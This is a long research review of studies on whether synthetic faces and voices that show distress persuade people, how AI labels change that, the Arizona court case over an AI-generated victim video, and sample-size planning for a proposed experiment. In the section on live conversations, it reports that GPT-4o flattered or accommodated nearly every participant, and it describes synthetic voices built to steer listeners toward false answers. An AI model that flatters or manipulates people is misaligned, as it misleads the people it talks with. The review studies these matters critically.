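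Listeners who thought the speaker was human gave higher ratings for trust (by 1.16 points on a seven-point scale) and empathy (by 1.25). They were also more willing to follow the speaker's advice, by 14.9 points out of 100. The reported effect on willingness to donate was very large, at 0.80 on a scale where the maximum is roughly 1. If you picked one listener at random from each group, the one told the voice was human would be more willing to donate at least nine times out of ten.

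Emotion made less difference, with no significant effect on advice-following and small effects on trust and empathy. Sad speech drew about 0.4 points more empathy than angry speech, but an interaction of −0.78 with the human label more than canceled this. If the coefficients have their usual meaning, sadness increased empathy compared with anger when listeners thought the speaker was an AI, and slightly reduced it when they thought the speaker was human. This would be a remarkable finding if it held up, but small samples often produce such results by chance.

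A sample of 53 is too small to support firm conclusions. Split into two groups, it gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. For sad clips, the label changed trust by 0.73 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.3, so its effect on trust in a sad voice could be modest or very large. The participants were also young adults from a single Chinese university, and the label was part of an artificial task that gave them little other information to judge by.

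A more basic limit is that the donation request came only in a neutral or an angry voice, so the results can't show whether a sad voice raises donations or whether an AI label would remove any increase. The label probably lowers trust and compliance, but by an unknown amount. The same may not be true for faces.

### Does expressiveness pay off for an artificial speaker?

Expressive delivery might create less goodwill toward AI speakers than toward humans if people treat AI speakers as outsiders. *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) tested this with cloned voices, which imitate a particular person. Eight people each said ten short factual statements in both a confident and a doubtful tone, and a Huawei voice assistant made a cloned version of each recording. Forty listeners rated the resulting 320 clips on 16 scales.

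The human originals scored higher than their clones on most scales, by 1.06 standard deviations for emotional richness and 0.60 for trustworthiness. The researchers then combined ratings that tended to rise and fall together into a few broader scores. Human voices that scored higher on "vocal expressiveness" also scored higher on "social appeal", but the clones showed no such relationship.

The study is better evidence about forceful delivery than about distress, because its expressiveness score rested mainly on how fast, loud, squeaky, dominant and confident a voice sounded. A whispered confession would score low, so the result does not show that a synthetic messenger gains nothing by sounding emotional. On the separate scales, the clones gained more than the human voices did from sounding confident. The clones lacked the higher pitch of the confident human recordings, so the two sets of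 voices differed physically as well as in origin.

In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri had 75 people rate human and synthetic voices that said "Kids are talking by the door" in a neutral, happy, sad or angry way. Listeners often mistook the synthetic voices for human. They found both kinds of voice more attractive when the speaker sounded happy than when the speaker sounded sad or angry, and were more eager to interact with the happy speakers. Emotion seemed to affect listeners' responses to both kinds of voice in much the same way, even with generators from 2022.

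*Synthetically Expressive* (2025), a study of virtual characters, found that synthetic voices and gestures dampened emotional responses. The combinations of voice and gesture that best preserved empathy all used a natural voice. In contrast, Jonas and Taddicken's *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?* found that German listeners rated a voice AI as more trustworthy when it expressed empathy while giving scientific information. Jokes briefly lowered its trustworthiness.

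The findings of these studies conflict partly because the trembling-voice studies measured willingness to give and the cloned-voice study did not. A sad voice can be unattractive and still bring in donations, since people's willingness to help flood victims doesn't usually depend on whether they would enjoy talking to them.

### Tone of voice and decisions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest effects in this literature in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*. In their experiment, 36 people listened to female synthetic voices in Mandarin, then made choices about products and factual questions. The voices sounded authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant, in moderate and exaggerated versions. The researchers used them to try to steer listeners toward a target product or a false answer.

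An authoritative voice raised the selection rate from 22.7 to 77.3 percent for factual questions and from 2.9 to 61.7 percent for shopping. Zhang and colleagues express the second change as an increase of 2,027.6 percent, which is so large mainly because almost nobody chose the product at first. If the starting rate had been 5.8 percent, a difference of about one person in 36, the increase would have been 964 percent. The gain of 59 percentage points is easier to interpret and still strikingly large for a change of tone.

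The gain from an authoritative voice is unlikely to carry over to a weeping flood victim, because sounding authoritative is nearly the opposite of sounding distressed. The participants also had little reason to resist a suggestion about an unfamiliar product. The sample was small, so the true effects could be much smaller.

The results on intensity are more useful. Moderate versions often worked best for emotional and friendly tones, while exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. This fits with the loss of trust that Efthymiou found at the strongest tremor and with the complaints about theatrical voices in VOICE-H. None of these three findings is strong evidence alone, but together they are a good reason to test several strengths of distress. Listeners also preferred authoritative voices for factual questions and more emotional ones for shopping. A charity appeal is probably closer to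 shopping, though the experiment didn't include one.

### Live conversations at scale

Recorded clips can't respond to a listener, as current voice models can. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, an experiment from Brigham Young University, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds on a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave them male or female voices.

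Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when used to argue for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. Male voices showed no such drop. The average difference can therefore be zero even when the effect depends on the message, as with the sad and happy officials in the studies by van Kleef and colleagues.

The experiment varied the voice's gender rather than its emotion, but the same design could be used to test distress. With about 2,150 people per voice, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, which is roughly how much more video changes attitudes than text does. The other voice experiments that randomly assigned people to a tone could have detected only much larger differences.

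Several experiments published in 2026 used expressive or conversational voice models, though none isolated the persuasive effect of vocal emotion:

| Experiment | People | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face* | 616 | The AI's position on feminism | Conversation shifted opinions |
| Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues, in *No Hard Feelings* | 394 | Empathic or merely polite voice assistant | Empathy raised satisfaction after failures |
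| Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | 981 | Text, neutral voice or expressive voice, and the type of conversation | Personal conversations shifted preferences toward AI |

In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, people talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Their opinions moved toward whichever position the model had been told to hold, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone. This was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved, but it was related to how they felt about the conversation. The researchers didn't randomize the flattery, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it resembles the pattern for faces, where a messenger's manner affects people's opinion of the messenger more than their opinion of the message.

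Efthymiou and colleagues used a speech-to-speech model from Hume AI that detects emotion in the user's voice and adapts its own voice in response. Participants called a simulated bank about a missing $500. When the assistant kept misunderstanding them, average satisfaction was 4.34 with the empathic version and 3.36 with the polite one. When nothing went wrong, the two did equally well. The empathic version used different words as well as a different tone, so the gain could have come from either.

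The 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI shows that researchers can randomize vocal expressiveness among hundreds of people for weeks. Its main outcome, however, was whether people would rather discuss personal matters with a human or an AI, not whether an expressive voice changed their minds.

The agents in the phone experiment shared a prompt but not a script, because each composed its answers during the conversation. In a live test of distress, a speech-to-speech model told to sound upset may also choose sadder words, a problem that recorded clips avoid. Researchers can prevent this by having one model write the replies without knowing which voice will read them, and a separate synthesizer speak them. Frantzi and colleagues used a text model and a synthesizer in this way, though for other reasons.

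Even then, the conversations would differ. Someone who hears a trembling voice may stop arguing about the cost of the flood wall and ask whether the woman is all right, and the model will answer that question instead. This is an effect of the distress, so researchers shouldn't try to remove it. But they can keep the wording of the agent's opening statement identical and ask for the listener's opinion right after it, before the listener speaks. A second answer at the end of the call would then also reflect how the tremble changed the conversation.

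## What changes when the audience is told the messenger is artificial

Disclosure, or telling an audience that a messenger is AI-generated, could make a weeping messenger less persuasive in two ways. Viewers may discount everything she says, or they may accept her words as before but stop responding to her tears. The evidence on both is mixed. Real smiles lost much of their effect when researchers called the faces fake, and people say they would give less to a charity if they knew the child in its picture didn't exist. Yet labels haven't made AI-written political arguments less persuasive, and a faked confession can damage someone's reputation even among viewers who know it is fake. Some of these results differ because the studies compare different things.

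### Three comparisons that sound alike

If a campaign has a video of a real flood victim and a generated video of an invented one, researchers could use them to make three comparisons.

| Comparison | What differs | What the difference in gifts would show |
|---|---|---|
| Real against generated | The video | The effect of replacing the actual woman with the generated one, flaws and suspicions included |
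| Labelled against unlabelled | A notice on the generated video | The effect of disclosure on everyone who sees it, including viewers who had already guessed and viewers who don't believe it |
| Believed real against believed fake | What viewers think | The effect of the belief, but only if researchers assigned what viewers were told |

The last comparison is the easiest to get wrong. Viewers who think the woman is real may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing their gifts has the same flaw as comparing viewers by their sincerity ratings. Researchers can instead show everyone the same video and randomly tell some people that it is real and others that it is fake, which should make the groups alike. Fan and Liu did this with identical voices.

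A label and a belief also have different effects because labels don't change everyone's mind. Suppose that 30 percent of viewers think the woman is generated when there is no label and 80 percent do when there is one, and that the label lowers the average gift from $4.00 to $3.75. If it works only by changing that belief, then:

Effect of the belief = effect of the label ÷ share of viewers whose belief it changed = −$0.25 ÷ 0.50 = −$0.50

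Adding a label loses the campaign an average of 25 cents per viewer, counting viewers whose minds it didn't change about whether the messenger is real. Among viewers whose minds it did change, the estimated loss from believing she is artificial is 50 cents. This estimate is wrong if the label also affects viewers in another way, such as by making the campaign look honest.

None of these comparisons measures what disclosure does to the tears unless there is also a neutral version. In this invented example, the average gift falls after disclosure in both cases, but the tears stop working in only one:

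| | No label | Label, case A | Label, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | $4.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Weeping face | $4.60 | $4.10 | $3.50 |
| Display effect | +$0.60 | +$0.60 | $0.00 |

In case A, people distrust the whole appeal a little but still respond to the tears. In case B, the label removes the effect of the tears. Researchers who tested only the weeping video would see a loss of $0.50 or $1.10, but could not tell how much of it came from a weaker response to the tears.

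### Real smiles called fake

Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, did include neutral faces. They showed 30 people in Berlin a short film about computer-generated faces and told them they would see both real and artificial ones. The participants then saw photographs of 180 people who were smiling, angry or neutral, each preceded by the word "REAL" or "FAKE". All the photographs were genuine. Across participants, each face appeared equally often with each word and each expression, so the results can't be due to some faces looking more artificial than others.

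Participants rated each expression from very negative to very positive while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. They rated smiles labelled "FAKE" as less positive, and took longer to rate them. When participants thought a smile was real, their brain responses differed from those to a neutral face within about a fifth of a second, in signals that reflect early visual processing, and again shortly afterwards, in a signal associated with reflexive emotional reactions. Smiles labelled fake produced none of these differences, but they did produce a stronger response about half a second after the face appeared, which Eiserbeck and colleagues interpret as a sign of more effortful evaluation.

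Angry faces produced the usual responses with either label. The researchers had anticipated this possibility when they registered their predictions, because people may prioritize a threatening face whether or not it is real.

The study included no sad or frightened faces, so we don't know whether people would respond to distress as they did to anger or to smiles. Sadness is an unpleasant expression, like anger, but it signals a need for help rather than a threat, and people have less reason to help someone who doesn't exist. So I expect they would respond to sadness more as they did to the smiles, though this is a guess.

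The word "fake" may also have changed more than how real the photographs seemed. People often call an insincere smile "fake" but rarely describe anger that way. Some participants may therefore have taken the label to mean that the smile was insincere, even though the experimenter had explained what it meant. "Computer-generated" would have been less ambiguous. Every photograph also had a label, so part of the gap could come from "REAL" making smiles more effective than usual.

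The sample is small for a result that depends on comparing one difference with another. Eiserbeck and colleagues calculated that 18 people would be enough to detect an overall difference between faces called real and faces called fake, and raised the number to 30 partly to allow for more complicated comparisons. Each person rated 180 faces twice, which makes the averages more precise, but how strongly smiles lose their effect in other people remains uncertain. The study also measured only how people perceived the expressions, and a smile that looks slightly less positive might persuade just as well.

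### A label that contradicts the face

Eiserbeck and colleagues changed only what people were told. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues also varied the faces in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (October 2026). They showed 30 people photographs of real faces and AI-generated faces. Some had a small label in the corner that read "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and the rest had no label. Some of the labels were wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of whether the face was real or AI-generated.

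Whether the face was real made no clear difference to any of the three brain responses measured. Labels seemed to matter slightly more. An early response linked to attention was 0.19 microvolts larger when a face had a correct label than when it had none (95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.40). A later response linked to re-evaluation was 0.17 microvolts larger when the label was wrong (−0.02 to 0.36). Both intervals include zero, so these differences are tentative and shouldn't be reported as established effects.

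The result for wrong labels is also hard to square with the paper's main interpretation, that viewers can't tell the faces apart and have only the label to go on. If that were so, viewers' brains could not react differently to a wrong label than to a right one. The researchers had picked AI faces that looked artificial. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated 320 generated faces, and only the 82 that they consistently judged to be AI-generated were kept. (The main experiment lists 120 AI images, so some must have appeared more than once or come from outside that set.) A "Made by a human" label on such a face contradicts what viewers can see, so this case differs from that of a convincing flood victim with an accurate label.

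The eye-tracking results are firmer. Labels led people to look at AI faces about 4 percent more often and made each look about 5 percent shorter. The number of looks at real faces barely changed. However, the measured area covered the whole image, including the label, so the extra looks may have been glances at the label. This matters for video because a viewer reading a notice in the corner may miss an emotional cue such as a trembling lip.

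Mitrevska and colleagues also found that labels had no effect on a late brain response associated with emotional engagement, and they conclude that the effect of disclosure doesn't extend to emotion. They suggest that Eiserbeck and colleagues found otherwise because a smile adds emotional content that can't be separated from the source of the image. I don't think this criticism works, because Eiserbeck and colleagues compared the same smiles with neutral faces under both labels, so the emotional content was the same. A better explanation is that Mitrevska and colleagues didn't vary the expression, so there was no emotional display for a label to weaken. They also didn't measure trust or persuasion.

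### Giving to a child who doesn't exist

Charity ads are an obvious place to look for an effect of disclosure, because a picture of a needy child implies that the child exists. Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, tested this in three experiments with AI-generated children's faces. People were less willing to donate when they knew that the child was artificial, and the researchers link this to weaker emotional reactions, including less empathy. The experiments compared responses under different beliefs about whether the child was real, and they measured what people said they would give.

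Stated intentions may be unreliable here. Someone who has just learned that a charity used an invented child may say "I wouldn't give" to object to the practice. The same person may think mainly about hungry children in general when looking at a donation page with a real deadline.

Public comments have a similar problem. A 2026 analysis from the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI images and public comments about them, but did not measure how much money people gave. Such comments can reveal which objections people raise, and a charity would be unwise to ignore them. But people choose whether to comment, so the comments leave out donors who were moved, or who closed the page, without writing anything.

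The British charity Charity Right tried a more practical method, a split test, in which some people see an appeal with an AI image, others see one with a real image, and the charity compares their responses. Of the three methods, only this one can measure actual donations. But it tests disclosure only if the people who see the AI image are told that it is AI-generated. Pictures of different children can also vary in age, expression and visible hardship, any of which could change the result.

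So the evidence that disclosure reduces giving rests on what people say they would do. Three explanations would fit it, and they have different implications for a charity:

- Donors may feel less for a face when they know there is nobody behind it.
- They may conclude that the need is invented as well.
- They may resent the charity for using a trick, much as they suspect the motives behind sad faces in ordinary charity advertisements.

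A charity could address the last two explanations by describing a real program, or by saying that it used a generated face to protect a real child. Neither would help much if the first explanation is right, because the donor would understand the reason and still feel less.

### Influence that survives disclosure

Disclosure seems to make little difference to how persuasive written political arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, on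 how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

Disbelief can't explain this result, since 94.6 percent of those who saw a label believed it. With a third of the participants in each group, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. It could have missed a small effect, but it rules out anything like the very large effects of a label in Fan and Liu's experiment with voices. However, the label credited an *expert* AI model, which may have reassured people about the quality of the argument. The same argument might be slightly less persuasive with a plain "AI-generated" notice.

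In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. They warned some participants that the video was fake. Even people who believed the warning still used the video when they judged whether the person was guilty.

Psychologists call this continued influence, where information still affects people's reasoning after they learn that it is false. Viewers may think that nobody would bother to fake a confession by an innocent person, or they may just remember the confession better than the warning. But they heard a damaging claim as well as seeing a face, so the finding doesn't show that an *emotional display* still influences viewers after they are told the video is fake. Testing that would require showing some viewers the same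 confession delivered calmly.

A label's effect also depends on what appears around it. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Mitrevska and colleagues also review a finding that when some items carry a credibility warning, people find the items without one more believable.

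Both findings suggest that tests will find a larger effect when each person sees both labelled and unlabelled messengers than when each person sees only one. Eiserbeck's participants viewed faces while the labels "REAL" and "FAKE" alternated hundreds of times, which would draw attention to the distinction. Gallegos and colleagues' participants read a single political message. A person scrolling through a feed is somewhere between these two conditions.

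### The Pelkey video in an Arizona court

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona. After a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played the court an AI-generated video of her brother speaking words she had written. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that the figure forgave Horcasitas and told him that in another life they "probably could have been friends".

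The judge, Todd Lang, knew the messenger was artificial. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, the figure began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. Lang still responded, "I loved that AI." He added that it felt genuine to him and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted what others had told the court about his character.

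Here, the disclosure changed perceived realness but not perceived sincerity. Lang can't have thought he was watching Pelkey, but he described the forgiveness as Pelkey's own. That attribution may have been especially easy because Pelkey had existed, relatives and friends had just described him, and the video included genuine footage of him.

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, after prosecutors had asked for nine and the defense for seven. Because the state hadn't alleged any aggravating factors, this was the most he could impose. The video expressed forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". The video may still have lengthened the sentence by making the loss more vivid, or Lang may have decided on the term for other reasons, and nobody can know what he would have imposed without it.

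Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant the video to sway the judge, and she compared it to a powerful film. She also said that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks in the ruling refer to it several times.

Soon after the sentencing, OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) reported that Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who has studied AI in legal cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because the audience was a judge and not a jury.

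Horcasitas argued on appeal that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and that a lifelike recreation gave the words "an authority and authenticity" that had a psychological impact on the judge. The first phrase is the one most often associated with the case. Gault's headline attributes it to the court, but the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes and the later part of Gault's own article attribute it to Horcasitas. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), a technology lawyer's note on the ruling, also treats it as the defendant's claim.

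The state and Pelkey's family replied that the video was no different from any other shown at such hearings and was clearly credited to his sister, Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also called the video reliable because Wales had been close to Pelkey and the video agreed with something he had written, which another brother read in court.

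On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas hadn't objected at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, which is harder than showing an ordinary one. The three judges found that the video's unreliability met that standard. They wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between Wales's belief and her brother's own voice, because it presented what she imagined he would say as though he were saying it. The figure even called itself "a true representation" of him. The judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

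The judges objected to the AI video because it "does not reflect actual events", not only because it was highly emotional. They compared it with photographs shown to the court in an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The judges reasoned that those photographs came close to the limit but didn't cross it, because they captured something that had happened. They also had no objection to the genuine footage of Pelkey inside the video.

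The court then considered the video's effect on Lang to decide whether the error had harmed Horcasitas. The judges admitted that the record didn't show exactly how the video had influenced the sentence, but they found "no question it played a role" and concluded that it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. This is a legal finding based on what Lang said from the bench. A psychologist would want to see how other judges would sentence the same man without the video, or after hearing Wales read the words.

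Something slightly like that may now happen, because Horcasitas is waiting for a new sentence, though there is no firm date. Gault reports that the same judge, Lang, will decide it, and that Wales is prepared to read out the script herself. That would keep the words and remove the synthetic face and voice. But Lang has already seen the video and will know why the appeal court objected to it, so a shorter sentence wouldn't show that the video had lengthened the first one.

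### Does it matter whether the messenger exists?

The most promising way to reconcile these findings is that messages depend on their messengers in different ways. An argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it, so an AI label gives readers little cause to change their minds. An appeal to help a particular child loses its point if the child doesn't exist. The man in a deepfake confession is real, and viewers may still wonder about him after learning that the video is fake. Pelkey was also a real person, and Lang seems to have treated the generated face as a way of hearing about him.

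On this account, disclosure should greatly reduce the effect of tears from an invented flood victim. It should reduce the effect much less if viewers know the generated face stands in for a real resident who doesn't want to appear on camera. The face, voice, words and label could be identical in both cases.

There are at least two rival explanations. One is that disclosure mainly lowers people's opinion of the messenger and what they say they will do, and rarely changes beliefs or policy views. The experiment on health misinformation fits this, since people trusted AI speakers less but the corrections worked just as well. The other is that faces and voices depend on a belief in a person in a way that text doesn't, whatever the message is about. The explanations lead to different predictions for a weeping messenger with a label:

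| If the conflict comes from... | Invented victim | Generated face for an actual victim |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person exists | The tears lose most of their effect | The tears keep most of their effect |
| The outcome measured | Trust and stated intentions fall, support for the flood wall doesn't | The same |
| Faces and voices needing a person behind them | The tears lose most of their effect | The tears lose most of their effect |

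To choose between them, researchers would need to vary the tears, the label and what viewers learn about the person behind the face, and to record real gifts as well as support for the wall. No study described here did all of that. Eiserbeck and colleagues varied the expression and the label but measured only perception. The experiments on charity and political text varied what people were told about the source but didn't compare a calm messenger with a weeping one. I expect that whether the person exists matters most for gifts and least for opinions about the wall, because a town can need a flood wall whether or not the woman asking for it is real.

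## Designing the study and working out its result

A single study can test whether an AI label weakens the effect of a messenger's tears if it varies the tears and the label separately. The example here uses the synthetic flood victim, with invented planning figures and results. The arithmetic would be the same for real ones.

### Six groups and two formulas

Participants rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the river is to destroy more homes in the town within ten years if nobody builds a flood wall. They do this before and after the message. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of six groups:

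| Group | What people get | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated message | A calm synthetic speaker talks about recycling | No |
| Text only | The flood script in print | No |
| Neutral, unlabelled | The flood victim speaks calmly | No |
| Distressed, unlabelled | The same woman says the same words in tears | No |
| Neutral, labelled | The calm clip | Yes |
| Distressed, labelled | The weeping clip | Yes |

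The four groups that watch the flood victim form a 2 × 2 design, which includes every combination of two factors. The other two groups are controls: one reads the script as text, and the other gets an unrelated message. Subtracting the unrelated-message group's result from the text group's gives the effect of the words. Subtracting the text group's result from that of the group shown the neutral, unlabelled clip gives the medium effect. The text has to be the full script, because a short text did worse than every longer format in *Let's Get Reel*, so a shortened script would exaggerate the medium effect.

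The group that gets the unrelated message shows how much answers change when people just answer twice. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because earlier studies with their method had found almost no change. Researchers can't always assume this, since people in the avatar study chose less packaging the second time even without a conversation.

The display effect is a difference between two averages, and its interaction with disclosure is a difference between two display effects:

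Display effect without the label = distressed, unlabelled − neutral, unlabelled

Display effect with the label = distressed, labelled − neutral, labelled

Interaction = display effect with the label − display effect without it

If the tears help, a negative interaction means that the label weakens them.

### How many people a display effect needs

Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a display effect of 3 points with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

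With *n* people in each arm, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is 25 × √(2 ÷ *n*). An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random error would push the estimate below that line half the time. For 80 percent of estimates to clear it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. The square of that number is about 7.85, so:

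People per arm = 2 × 7.85 × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,090

Development Impact's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* reverses the same rule to find the smallest effect a given sample can detect. Rainey (2025), in *Power Rules*, uses a multiple of 2.5, which fits a one-sided test but would give only about 70 percent power with a two-sided test.

The rating before the message saves a lot of people. Someone who starts at 80 will probably finish near 80 whatever the clip does, and the analysis can subtract that predictable part. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the earlier one accounts for 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance in the later one. The remaining 36 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 instead of 25, and the number of people falls in the same proportion:

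| Correlation with the earlier rating | Variance left | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier rating | 100% | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 818 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 556 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 392 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 207 |

A pilot should check the correlation, because a plan for 392 people would be badly short if it turned out to be 0.5.

Asking the question beforehand may also shrink the effect, perhaps because people like to stay consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no significant shrinkage in six experiments and recommended asking beforehand. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this with 13,163 people by randomizing whether participants in six experiments answered the question beforehand, and ran each experiment in three samples.

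Three of the six experiments showed different people different messages, as the flood study does. In all nine comparisons from those experiments, the effect was smaller when people had answered beforehand. The reduction ranged from 10 to 56 percent and averaged about 25 percent, although only three of the nine differences were significant on their own.

If a true effect of 3 points shrank by a quarter to 2.25, the study with 392 people per arm would have about 56 percent power instead of 80. A cautious researcher would plan for the smaller effect, which would take about 700 people per arm to detect with 80 percent power. That is still far fewer than the 1,090 needed without the earlier rating, so the rating is worth having. Jordan and colleagues also recommend it for most experiments.

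### Why the interaction needs so many more

An interaction involves four averages, each with its own random error. Its standard error is 15 × √(4 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of people in each of the four cells. To detect an interaction of 3 points:

People per cell = 4 × 7.85 × 15² ÷ 3² ≈ 785, or 3,140 in all

Detecting a display effect of 3 points took 2 × 392 = 784 people, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. If the label only halves the effect of the tears, the interaction is 1.5 points, and the study needs about 3,140 people per cell, or 12,560 in all. This is about 16 times the original 784, the same multiple as in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

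The number therefore depends on what the researchers expect the label to do, a point that *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* develops into a classification of 12 types of interaction. For a display effect of 3 points without the label:

| What the label does to the tears | Display effect with the label | Interaction | People per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses their effect | −3 | −6 | 196 |
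| Removes it | 0 | −3 | 785 |
| Removes 70 percent of it | +0.9 | −2.1 | 1,602 |
| Halves it | +1.5 | −1.5 | 3,140 |

The example study puts 785 people in each of its six groups, 4,710 in total. That is enough to find out whether the label removes the effect of the tears, but not whether the label halves it. Combining the two label conditions gives 1,570 people who saw tears and 1,570 who didn't, which is enough to detect an average effect of 1.5 points. These figures hold if the tears work equally well for every messenger.

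### Why the number of messengers matters

A study with one synthetic woman measures only the effect of her tears, and another woman's tears might add more or make the message less persuasive. Suppose the display effect averages 3 points across all the messengers the researchers could have generated, with a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of messengers would then have an effect between 1 and 5 points, and for about one in fifteen the tears would reduce persuasion.

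The best arrangement is to show each participant one messenger and to make every messenger in both a neutral and a distressed version. A likeable face then raises belief in both versions, and the subtraction removes its influence. The variation in the display effect itself remains. With 392 people per arm and 4 messengers:

Variance from participants = 2 × 15² ÷ 392 ≈ 1.15

Variance from messengers = 2² ÷ 4 = 1

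Standard error = √(1.15 + 1) ≈ 1.47

The true effect of 3 points is now 2.05 standard errors instead of 2.8. That is barely above the threshold of 1.96, so only about 53 percent of estimates would be significant. With 16 messengers, the second variance drops to 2² ÷ 16 = 0.25, the standard error drops to 1.18, and power rises to about 72 percent.

The table extends this to other numbers of messengers. The last column gives the chance of a false positive if tears have no average effect but the researchers analyze the data as if every messenger were the same.

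| Messengers | Standard error | Power | False positives if the analysis ignores messengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 26% | 35% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 53% | 15% |
| 8 | 1.28 | 65% | 10% |
| 16 | 1.18 | 72% | 8% |
| 32 | 1.13 | 76% | 6% |

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives formulas for this and many other designs, along with an online calculator. Its formula for this design also gives an effect of 2.05 standard errors with 4 messengers and 2.54 with 16, but a user has to enter the messengers' standard deviation as 1 instead of 2 because the paper codes the two versions as +1 and −1, which halves every effect.

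Recruiting more participants can't fully make up for a shortage of messengers. With 16 messengers, about 500 people per arm would restore power to 80 percent. With 4, about 3,070 would be needed, and with 3, no number would be enough.

All these power figures use a normal approximation, which overstates power when there are few messengers. With 4 messengers, the researchers have only four differences from which to estimate how much messengers vary, and a test that allows for this uncertainty has a threshold of 3.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. With this kind of test, power is about 30 percent for 4 messengers and 66 percent for 16.

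Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the emphasis on using many stimuli. He argues that 5 to 10 well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough, and that researchers should worry more about whether those stimuli work for the supposed reason than about whether the results extend to others. He wants them to plot the effect of each stimulus separately.

Tears could help some messengers and hurt others, and an average could hide this. In one example, students picked partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. For the Black people pictured, the pose seemed to make no difference overall, with 23 percent chosen in one pose and 22 percent in the other. But about half of the individual photographs showed a significant effect, some in each direction, and the average size of the change was almost 13 percentage points.

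Simonsohn is right about the plots, and careful selection matters however many messengers a study uses. But a general claim about synthetic distress has to extend to untested messengers, and generators have made extra messengers easy to produce. Sixteen that vary in age, gender and voice would be a good target, provided each pair of clips passes its pretest. In the example study, about 98 people would see each version of each messenger, so random error alone would often move a single messenger's estimate by 2 points and sometimes by 4. The plot should therefore also show the spread expected if every messenger had the same effect.

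### What to register in advance

A preregistration is a dated plan that the researchers file before they see any results. It stops them, perhaps without noticing, from choosing whichever analysis turns out best. For the flood study it should state:

- the two formulas, and which of them is the main test
- the number of people in each group, and when recruitment stops
- the messengers, the rule for choosing them, and how the analysis allows for differences between them
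- the smallest effect that would matter in practice
- every exclusion, all based on what happened before the message.

The last item rules out dropping viewers who found the woman insincere or guessed that she was synthetic, because the tears may have caused those judgments.

Costello and colleagues screened participants before random assignment. They kept only people who rated a conspiracy theory between 25 and 75 on a scale of 0 to 100, which left everyone room to move in either direction. Among them, ratings before the conversation had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. The flood study could screen the same way and might need fewer people, but its results would apply only to undecided people.

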